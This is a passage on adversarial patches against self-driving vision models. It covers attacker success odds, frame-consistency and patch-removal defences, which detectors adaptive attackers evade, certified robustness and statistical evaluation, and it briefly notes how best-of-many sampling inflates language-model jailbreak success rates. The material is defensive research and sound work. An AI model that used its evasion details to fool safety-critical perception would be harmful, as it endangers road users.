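Other parts of a driving system can block an attack that fools its vision model. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* tested patches on three complete driving programs in simulation. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three, and in a control test on one of them, a patch of random noise had no effect. Patches designed to steer the car off course changed the vision models' steering output in two of the programs, but the cars stayed on course. In one program, rules based on satellite positioning overrode that output. In the other, the attack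 failed even with those rules switched off, probably because of the software that turns a planned path into steering commands. Repeating the attack with the same patch would not help against such a system.

### The cost of another try

If failures carry no risk, an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average, so each success costs 20 times as much as one attempt. Risk limits how long the attacker can continue. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability q of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign. An attacker who otherwise keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability

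p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose an attack works on 5% of attempts, and the attacker keeps trying until it works or a failure exposes them. The chance that the attack eventually works is 84% if each failure has a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, 34% if that chance is 10%, and 10% if it is 50%. Even a modest chance of exposure can therefore do more to stop a weak attack than halving its success rate would.

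The number of tries and the cost of failure differ greatly between uses. This table assumes independent chances of 10% each, purely for illustration.

| Aim | Successes needed | Chance of achieving it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one camera unnoticed | 1 of 1 | 10% |
| Pass five cameras unnoticed | 5 of 5 | 0.001% |
| Pass an identity check that locks after three tries | 1 of 3 | 27.1% |
| Cause an error in any of 100 passing cars | 1 of 100 | 99.997% |

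The success rate that matters against a camera is how often someone gets past without it recording anything useful, not the share of frames in which the attack works. Someone who would merely prefer not to be recorded loses little by trying a pattern that works 10% of the time, but even 90% may be too low for someone who would face serious consequences from a single recording, especially on a route with several cameras.

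A lockout limits the number of tries against one account. If a disguise works on 10% of tries, three independent tries give a 27.1% chance of at least one success. Tries with the same disguise in the same light are likely to give similar results, so the true chance is probably between 10% and 27.1%. A lockout offers less protection if the attacker can target any account, because three tries on each of 100 accounts allow 300 tries in total unless the system also limits attempts across accounts.

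An attacker who wants to make one particular car crash may get only one chance, and may have to fool the car for long enough to defeat its tracker. A patch left beside a road gives the attacker another chance with every passing car, for no extra effort. If it causes a dangerous error in 0.1% of cars and 1,000 cars pass each day, it will cause an average of one error a day. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one error on any given day. If all the cars run the same software and respond alike, there might be no errors for years and then a thousand in one day. The long-run average is the same in both cases, so a low success rate can still justify a defence when many people are exposed and each error could kill someone.

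## What inconsistent success means for detection

If a patch works from one position and fails from the next, a vision model will give different outputs for the same object. A defender can run the model on several frames, on images from several cameras or on altered copies of one image, and treat disagreement as a warning.

If an attack fools a detector in 60% of frames, independently, it will succeed in all ten of a set of ten frames only 0.6% of the time, so a defender who compares ten frames will almost always see a disagreement. But detections also vary between frames when there is no attack. In the road tests described earlier, YOLO v3 found a clean stop sign in only about 80% of frames from 20 to 25 metres. The table compares two alarm rules, assuming independent frames. The first raises an alarm at any disagreement, and the second only if the less common result appears in at least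 three of the ten frames.

| Case | Alarm at any disagreement | Alarm at three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sign, found in 95% of frames | 40% | 1.2% |
| Clean sign, found in 80% of frames | 89% | 32% |
| Hiding attack, works in 60% of frames | 99.4% | 82% |
| Hiding attack, works in 95% of frames | 40% | 1.2% |

The second rule separates the weaker attack from a clean sign that the detector recognises well, but less clearly from a distant clean sign. Neither rule can distinguish the stronger attack from a well-recognised clean sign, because the detector is equally consistent in both cases. These rules are therefore least effective against the attacks most likely to change what a car does.

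The comparison is even weaker when neighbouring frames are similar. If an attack works in half of all frames and each frame has a 90% chance of repeating the previous result, all ten frames give the same result 39% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the frames were independent.

### Comparing altered copies

In 2017, two groups tried to disrupt perturbations before the classifier processed the image. Guo, Rana and colleagues, in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, used fixed and random changes such as compression and cropping. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random, so that the attacker couldn't know which pixels the pattern would land on. Both groups wanted the classifier to label the altered image correctly. A detection method instead compares the classifier's outputs for the image before and after it is altered.

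Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, applied this comparison to driving video. They reduced the number of brightness levels in each frame, ran YOLO v3 on the original and reduced versions, and measured how much the detected boxes, labels and confidence scores differed. They treated a difference above a threshold as a sign of attack. Reducing the brightness levels also changed the results for clean frames, mostly for small objects, so the researchers gave small boxes less weight.

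A stronger transformation made the test less accurate. When the attack was a digital perturbation optimised against the detector, the method judged about 84% of frames correctly with 128 brightness levels per colour, but only 59% with eight. The coarser version probably changed the output for many clean frames too, which would make them harder to distinguish from attacked ones.

Another approach adds random noise to many copies of an image and counts how many keep the original label. Tabacof and Valle's experiments, described earlier, give some reason to expect this to work, since clean images withstood noise much better than adversarial ones. The next table shows how such a test would behave near a flat decision boundary. The test adds noise with standard deviation σ to 20 copies and raises an alarm if fewer than 18 keep the original label.

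| Distance from the boundary | Chance that one copy keeps its label | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 54% | 99.9% |
| 1σ | 84% | 64% |
| 2σ | 98% | 1% |

The test measures how close an image is to a boundary, so it flags an adversarial image that barely crosses the boundary but misses one that lies well past it. It also flags a clean image 1σ from the boundary 64% of the time. An unaltered photograph of a faded sign at dusk may be closer to a boundary than a strong attack is. The test is particularly poorly suited to physical patches because they usually make large changes, which can move an image far past the boundary.

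### Comparing frames, cameras and models

Video gives a defender new views without any artificial changes. Li and Velipasalar extended their method to raise an alarm only if the two versions of the video disagreed for three frames in a row. If the single-frame test flags 10% of clean frames and 80% of attacked frames, and its results are independent across frames, this rule cuts false alarms to 0.1% but detection to 51%. The lower detection rate may be acceptable because a tracker ignores most errors that last only a frame or two.

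In the paper's experiments, the three-frame rule raised accuracy against the optimised attack from 72% to 85%. However, the paper also reports a single-frame accuracy of about 84% for what seems to be the same transformation and attack. The gain from using three frames could therefore be 13 percentage points or only about one.

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) compares frames more directly. The method estimates how each part of the scene has moved since an earlier frame, then shifts the earlier frame's pixels to predict the current one. It runs the model on both the predicted and the real frame. If the scene has moved normally but the model's outputs differ greatly, the method treats the real frame as adversarial. The researchers report detecting more than 95% of adversarial frames, with each check taking 0.03 to 0.4 seconds.

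Larger perturbations were harder to detect. Xiao and colleagues report the chance that the method ranks a random adversarial frame as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. For object detection with one earlier frame, the score fell from 98.3% to 83.5% as the maximum pixel change rose from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Using five earlier frames raised the score at 32 levels to about 95%.

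These attacks altered the video digitally. A printed patch moves with the object it is attached to, so it appears in both the predicted frame and the real one, and the model may make the same error on each. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues therefore describe AdvIT as vulnerable to patches that stay the same from frame to frame.

Their own system, PercepGuard, instead checks an object's label against the boxes that a tracker draws around it in successive frames. A small neural network predicts the object's class from the boxes' shapes, positions and movement. If a detector labels something a person but its boxes are wide and move like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It can do so even if the attack succeeds in every frame, because it doesn't compare the label with earlier labels. It needs about five frames, or a sixth of a second of ordinary video.

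On recorded driving video, PercepGuard raised false alarms for about 5% of clean objects. Man and colleagues then digitally added patches that made a detector label cars as people. The table shows how many of these errors PercepGuard caught with a 60-by-60-pixel patch in a 416-by-416-pixel image. A patch that size was large enough to cover the back of most cars in the recordings.

| Attacker | Data PercepGuard used | Errors caught |
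|---|---|---|
| Unaware of PercepGuard | Boxes | 100% |
| Aware | Boxes | 85.7% |
| Aware | Boxes and speeds | 99.4% |
| Aware, also falsifies the car's own speed | Boxes and speeds | 85.3% |
| Aware, also falsifies the car's own speed and lidar data | Boxes and speeds | 72.7% |

Adding speed data seems to restore nearly all the lost protection, since a person shouldn't be able to keep pace with a car at 40 miles per hour. But the first two rows use real recordings and the others use simulated driving, so some of the improvement may come from the change in data. In the last two rows, the attacker must also falsify other sensors at the right moment, which is far harder than printing a patch.

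For a physical test, the team mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a vehicle and also tried a projector. PercepGuard caught 43 of the 45 attacks that fooled the detector. If those trials were independent, the result is compatible with a true detection rate from about 85% to 99%. Both missed attacks used ordinary pictures of people and happened at 2 miles per hour, a plausible walking speed for a person.

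*VOGUES* describes a related method that checks whether an object's parts behave consistently over time. Its average detection rate is 96.78%, and its false-alarm rate is 3.29%. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues propose combining several kinds of reasoning to detect misclassified objects.

Methods that check an object's movement can't help if the detector never finds the object, because there is no track to examine. Man and colleagues suggest checking the camera against another sensor, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A second camera on the same car, a metre from the first, would see a sign 20 metres away from a direction less than three degrees different, so a patch that tolerates 15 degrees would probably fool both. The view changes far more as the car drives towards the sign.

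A second model can also expose a hiding attack, as the outline-tracing model did in the car test by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit. Comparing the two models' outputs gives no warning if both fail together, which is more likely when they share a feature-extracting network.

### Attackers who know about the check

A high detection rate means little if the tested attacks weren't designed to avoid detection. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and concluded that detection was much harder than researchers had thought. Many methods missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use.

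The following year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that defences relying on the fragility of perturbations lost much of their measured protection when evaluators optimised attacks against them. The original tests had shown that existing perturbations were fragile, but an attacker could make new ones that weren't. The 3D-printed turtle had already demonstrated this for changes of viewpoint.

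Defenders of consistency checks can reply that a physical attacker faces a harder task, because the object has to keep one appearance while its size, angle and lighting change, and must also satisfy the check throughout. The PercepGuard results partly support this. Attackers who knew about the system both fooled the detector and avoided an alarm in about 12.6% of cases in digital tests with the largest patches, but never in the physical tests. Man and colleagues found that the bounding boxes the attackers tried to control became even less stable in the real world.

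Xiao and colleagues also report that AdvIT's detection rate barely changed when they attacked it with full knowledge of the method, using EOT to account for its randomness. But this shows only that one attack failed, and a better one might succeed. Li and Velipasalar don't report testing their method against an attack designed to defeat it.

The reply is also weaker than it seems, because a serious attacker already wants a patch that works throughout an approach. Making a patch more reliable is largely the same task as making it harder to detect by comparing frames, although the attacker would still have to get past any separate check on movement or speed.

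### Guarantees and their limits

Randomized smoothing avoids the contest between attacks and defences by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. The method classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if a label wins with probability p, greater than one half, under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation smaller than

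σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the winning label. This is the earlier flat-boundary formula solved for distance, but the proof holds for a boundary of any shape. The system can't know p exactly, so it estimates a safe lower limit from a large sample, with a small chance of error.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the guarantee covers perturbations up to 0.32, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5 measures about 43 on this scale, more than 130 times as large. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't cover this patch. Raising σ extends the guarantee to larger perturbations, but heavy noise also makes ordinary images harder to classify.

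Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that casts doubt on many claims about detecting attacks. In the paper, a robust attack detector must label the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either give the correct label or reject the image. Tramèr showed that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never rejects an image and labels it correctly despite any alteration up to ε/2.

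To see why, suppose the detector is robust up to a distance of 2 and the classifier receives an image altered by at most 1. If the detector accepts the image, its label is correct. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within a distance of 1 for one that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds because the clean image is one of them. Any image it finds lies within 2 of the clean image, so the detector's label for it is correct.

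The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to turn unlimited computing time into much better robustness, so a detector's reported results are suspect if they imply a record-breaking classifier. He examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best then available. One had a reported accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, not ones designed to defeat them.

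Results for defences with mathematical guarantees matched the theorem much better. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for pixel changes of up to 4 brightness levels, and a separate detector had 37% for changes of up to 8 levels.

The theorem assumes a measure of distance in which two steps of length 1 can never take you farther than 2. Patch size, as researchers usually define it, breaks this rule. Suppose two copies of an image each have a small patch, one in the top left corner and the other in the bottom right. Each copy differs from the clean image by one small patch, but a single patch that turned one copy into the other would have to cover nearly the whole image. Tramèr therefore leaves patches as an open question. His result gives no direct reason to doubt a patch detector, though the lesson about testing with fixed attacks still applies.

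### Defences against printed patches

Most patch defences try to find the patch in a single image and remove it before the object detector runs, rather than look for unstable outputs. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark compared nine such methods on 11 object detectors, using patches made with full knowledge of each detector but not of the defence. The table shows the detectors' average precision for people in digital images and the lowest result in any test. The last column describes separate tests with patches designed to defeat the defence.

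| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average | Lowest | When attackers target it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | – |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5% | 55.8% | Weakened |
| PAD | Segmentation | 76.1% | 41.0% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9% | 46.9% | Weakened |
| LGS | Sharp pixel changes | 71.6% | 29.6% | Weakened |
| SAC | Segmentation | 60.9% | 20.6% | Easily bypassed |
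| Jedi | Unusually dense detail | 58.9% | 19.0% | Fairly robust |
| Zmask | Excessive activity inside the network | 56.7% | 6.4% | Fairly robust |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the differences to whether a patch can still work without the property a defence looks for. LGS is relatively easy to evade because it looks for sharp pixel changes, which a patch can do without. Patches changed to evade Jedi or Zmask tend to be weaker attacks, but those two defences were among the least effective against ordinary patches. PAD did well in both tests but took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car.

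Defences that did well on digital images generally did well on photographs of printed patches too, and LGS and NAPGuard removed the printed patch in the examples the paper shows. PAD was the exception. It found the patches but often mistook people for patches as well, and erasing a pedestrian has the same effect as a successful hiding attack. Several methods with lower digital scores overtook PAD on the photographs.

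The paper doesn't describe printing any patches made to defeat a defence. The physical test therefore shows that several defences still work when patches are printed and photographed, but not that they would work against patches printed by an attacker who knew the defence.

Patches that look like natural pictures were also harder to remove. Against one type, SAC made no difference to average precision and NAPGuard raised it by 8 points, compared with 43 points against a more conventional patch. This is partly because the natural-looking patches were weaker attacks, leaving average precision at 73% with no defence, so there was less damage to repair. Training on a wider range of patches helped. Retraining SAC on the team's collection raised its result against a T-shirt pattern that wasn't in the training data from 34% to 64%.

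The benchmark also included DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, two defences whose guarantees hold only if the number and size of patches stay within stated limits. With YOLO v3 and one patch per image, average precision was about 69% with either defence, 87% with NutNet and 32% with no defence. A buyer would have to choose between NutNet's higher measured precision and a lower result that new attacks within those limits can't overturn.

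### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one sign in 100,000 carries an attack, and a test detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1% of clean signs. Among 10 million signs, 100 carry an attack and the test finds 99 of them. It also raises 99,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. With PercepGuard's false-alarm rate of 5%, about one alarm in 5,000 would be real.

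The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of all alarms to be real. Adding a second test with the same error rates would help a great deal if the two tests made mistakes independently. About 9% of the alarms raised by both tests would then be real. But glare, distance or a branch in front of the sign is likely to cause mistakes in both tests, so the true figure would probably be lower.

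The absence of an alarm can be just as misleading. If the test catches 99% of attacks, a sign that passes has about a one in 10 million chance of carrying an attack. But a frame-comparison test may miss almost all patches that fool the model in nearly every frame, and a sign that passes is then about as likely to carry such a patch as it was before the test.

A defender's response to disagreement should therefore depend on how much harm it would do if the alarm were false. A car that took another look, relied more on lidar or slowed slightly could tolerate many false alarms. One that braked hard at every inconsistency would be dangerous and would give attackers an easy way to stop it. Alarms collected from many cars could be more useful than any single alarm. If ten cars pass a clean sign and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that five or more report it is about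 one in 40 million. A faded or half-hidden sign could draw many reports because the false alarms would no longer be independent, but someone should inspect that sign too.

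## How to evaluate a physical attack

A success rate should estimate a specific quantity, such as how often a certain car on ordinary streets would fail to recognize a stop sign with an adversarial patch. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that success rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and the estimates are accurate.

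Jailbreaks are attempts to make a language model comply with harmful requests. One published comparison of jailbreaks gave a new method a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. But the new method's rate came from the best of 392 responses to each request, and the older method's from a single response. If each response has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. The two rates therefore don't show which method is better.

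Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to a language model 50 times each, with its randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one try succeeded. Another study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model, though it judged success differently. The control therefore needs as many tries as the attack. The same applies to road signs. If a detector finds a clean sign in 95% of frames, and its misses are independent, it has a 92% chance of missing the sign at least once in 50 frames. A study that counted at least one miss in 50 frames as a successful hiding attack would then report a 92% success rate for a sign with no attack on it.

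Errors in judging success can also distort a comparison. In a car test, the judge might be a passenger watching the dashboard or software that matches detected boxes to signs. Suppose an attack actually fools each of two systems half the time, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on each. The measured rates can still be 60% and 46% if the judge mistakes failures for successes more often on one system. Checking a sample of decisions by hand for each system would reveal this bias. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how choices about attempts, averaging and judges change the conclusions within a single benchmark.

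Results for physical attacks also depend on the viewing conditions. *PADetBench* reports different results from the attacks' original papers and attributes the differences to newer detectors and more demanding conditions. The safest way to compare two attacks is to rerun both on the same models under the same conditions.

### Fixing the attack first

Researchers should choose the pattern, its size and position, the rule for success and the number of runs before testing. Otherwise they may pick a patch that succeeded by luck. Suppose ten patches each work 20% of the time and each gets five trials. There is a 45% chance that at least one patch succeeds three or more times, and a report on that patch alone would show a success rate of at least 60%. Researchers can avoid this by testing the chosen patch again in new trials.

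The test report should also name the printer, paper and camera. In their survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues expect high-resolution printers and smooth paper to preserve more of a pattern, and cameras with more pixels to record more of it. Testing several prints of the same design would show whether the result depends on one unusually good print.

Researchers who rebuild someone else's attack need to check that their version works. Before testing on cars, Wang and colleagues ran each rebuilt attack on the model and at the distances used in the original paper. RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), and SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time (60.5% in the original). Without this check, the failures on commercial cars could have been due to poor copies. The check can't rule that out entirely, because a copy may match the original on one model but transfer less well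 to others, as the copy of FTE did.

Researchers need to publish failures too. Bagley and colleagues ran physical tests of whether their patches transferred to other detectors, but left out the results because the patches transferred too poorly. If other teams do the same, an average of published physical transfer rates will be too high.

### Controls for each model

Alternating runs with the clean and the patched object keeps a change in light from affecting only one of them. The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (2025) calls two cases that differ only in the property under test a "minimal pair". Testers need the clean object to calculate attack gain, and a sheet of random noise shows how much any printed sheet would contribute.

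The digital tests by Bagley and colleagues show why each model needs its own controls. The table gives average precision for people, with each detector's score on clean images set to 100. The team optimised the patch against YOLO v2.

| Detector | With random noise | With the patch | Drop from clean | Drop from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 92.2 | 22.2 | 77.8 | 70.0 |
| DETR | 77.7 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 28.8 |
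| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 68.9 | 31.1 | 25.7 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.4 | 78.3 | 21.7 | 10.1 |

After subtracting the effect of random noise, the patch was about equally strong against DETR and Faster R-CNN. Noise alone lowered DETR's performance by 22 points and Faster R-CNN's by only about 5, which makes the patch seem much stronger against DETR when the baseline is clean images.

### Choosing conditions and targets

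A patch may work only in the conditions its designers planned for, so the test should include places, cameras, distances and light levels that they did not use. Under the ISO/IEC draft, testers should similarly keep test data independent of training data where practical. They should also measure each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations.

Reporting results by condition prevents an average from hiding the extremes. Yuan and Zhang measured an overall rate of 45% for printed patches, but the rates for separate ranges of distance and angle varied from almost 0% to 67%. Testers should choose these ranges in advance, because someone who draws the boundaries after seeing the results can make a distance look safer or more dangerous than it is. The ISO/IEC draft allows testers to break results down by region but requires them to justify the breakdown.

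Testing several models guards against mistaking one model's weakness for a general one, but testing only a few can't show how common the weakness is. In the commercial tests, attacks fooled one car out of four. Even if those four were a random sample of car models, the 95% confidence interval for the share of vulnerable models would run from 0.6% to 81%, and more drives in the same four cars wouldn't narrow it.

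Whole systems also need testing, because an attack that hides an object in most frames may not change what the car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware, in which the vehicle's actions affect what its camera sees next. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* also recommends defining test scenarios systematically so that others can reproduce them.

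The researchers also need to state the rule that turns frames into an action, because the same recording can count as a success under one rule but not another. Publishing the result and camera position for every frame would let other researchers apply their own system's rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that mismatched success rates are often impossible to correct afterwards without such records.

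### How many runs

The chance that n independent runs all fail, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, also shows how high the true success rate p could plausibly be. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

| Runs, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the true rate (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

From about 20 runs upwards, 3 divided by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit.

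These limits affect what we can conclude from the commercial car tests. FTE failed in all 30 drives, but there were only three drives for each of the ten combinations of source model, car and sign. Any one combination could therefore have a true success rate of up to 63%. The average rate across all ten is probably below 9.5%. That limit holds even if the ten rates differ, because for any given average, 30 failures in a row are most likely when the rates are equal.

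Partial success is also hard to measure with few runs. Ten successes in 20 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%, and 50 in 100 give 40% to 60%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many runs.

Attack gain is even less certain, because it compares two rates that each have sampling error. Suppose a detector misses the clean sign in 2 of 20 runs and the patched sign in 8 of another 20. The gain is 30 percentage points, but the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 55 points.

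### Frames, drives and places

All these calculations assume independent trials, and the frames of one video aren't independent. The stop sign in the *ShapeShifter* test fooled the detector in all 367 frames of one drive. If the frames were independent, this would rule out any success rate below 99.2%. Counted as one successful trial, the drive rules out only rates below 5%.

With several drives, the answer lies between these extremes. If there are k drives with m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between two frames from the same drive, the recording is worth about

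km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. The table applies this to ten drives of 100 frames, with an attack that works in half of all frames.

| Correlation within a drive | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 0.1 | 92 | ±10 points |
| 0.5 | 20 | ±22 points |
| 1 | 10 | ±31 points |

At a correlation of 0.5, recording 1,000 frames per drive instead of 100 would still give the equivalent of only 20 trials. Ten more drives would double that. The simplest safe method is to calculate one result per drive and count each drive as one trial.

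Sometimes even the drive is too small a unit. Twenty drives past one sign can measure the attack at that junction, but a claim about junctions in general needs many junctions, with each counted as one trial. Yuan and Zhang took about 2,100 photographs of printed patches, but in only seven scenes, each with its own object and patch, so they have only seven trials for a claim about scenes in general. The repeated photographs still help show where each patch works within its scene.

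### Weighting by exposure

Once the success rate is known for each condition, the average for a particular camera depends on how often it sees each one. Suppose a camera takes 80% of its frames from beyond 3 metres and 20% from 1 to 3 metres, all within 15 degrees of head-on. Using Yuan and Zhang's rates for printed patches, the average is

0.8 × 24.70% + 0.2 × 60.71% = 31.9%.

The same measurements give very different answers with other weights.

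| Views that count | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The camera above | 31.9% |
| All eight ranges of distance and angle, equally | 39.3% |
| All the researchers' photographs, equally | 45.3% |
| Only views within 1 m and 15° of head-on | 62.6% |
| Only the most favourable range (1–3 m, beyond 45°) | 66.9% |

The 45.3% depends on where the researchers stood, so it applies to a real camera only if that camera records the object from a similar mix of positions. The weights also need to be measured, for instance from a week of ordinary footage. If the first camera took 60% of its frames from beyond 3 metres instead of 80%, its average would rise to 39.1%.

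The weighted average is a share of frames, so if a camera takes many frames of each visitor before it acts, the tester should first apply the camera's decision rule to each visit and then average over visits. Frames that can't affect the decision, such as those taken when it is too late for a car to brake, should get no weight.

### Average and worst cases

The weighted average suits a patch left in place, because the views depend on the passing cameras. An attacker who can pick the spot will choose the best part of the operational envelope. In the example above, this attacker's success rate would be 66.9%, more than twice the first camera's average.

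However, the best result in a large table is often partly luck. Suppose a patch works exactly half the time under each of 90 conditions, and a team runs 20 independent trials of each. There is an 85% chance that at least one condition will show 15 or more successes, a rate of at least 75%. To estimate the worst case, the team should use one set of trials to find the condition where the patch works most often, and a separate set to measure its success rate there.

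How much the attacker knows about the system also matters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) says white-box tests measure a system's vulnerability to worst-case attackers, while attacks made with little or no knowledge of the system are the most practical. A transfer test therefore can't replace a white-box test. NIST also says testers should evaluate defences against strong attacks adapted to them.

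### Guidance from standards bodies

Published guidance covers testing in general better than it covers printed objects. NIST's paragraph on physical attacks mentions distance, angle, light and camera limitations, but doesn't set out a test for them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview of robustness assessment, covers statistical, formal and empirical methods. ISO/IEC's TS 42119-2 (2025) covers how to choose test methods according to an AI system's risks. IEEE's standard 3129-2023 (2023) deals more directly with image recognition and provides test specifications and indicators for interference and adversarial attacks.

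The December 2025 draft standard DIS 24029-3 has a short clause on adversarial robustness, which suggests measuring how often a model misclassifies inputs altered by up to a fixed amount. This suits faint digital changes, but a printed patch changes a small area by far more than such limits usually allow. The clause doesn't mention printed objects, distances or angles.

The draft's general rules are more useful for physical tests, especially its requirement to set the pass threshold before the assessment. But in tests of a specific disturbance, a system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, so it can pass a small test by luck. With a threshold of 5%, a system that an attack fools 30% of the time would pass a three-run test 34% of the time. Comparing the upper confidence limit with the threshold would prevent this, but a system would then need at least 59 independent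 runs to pass, even with no failures.
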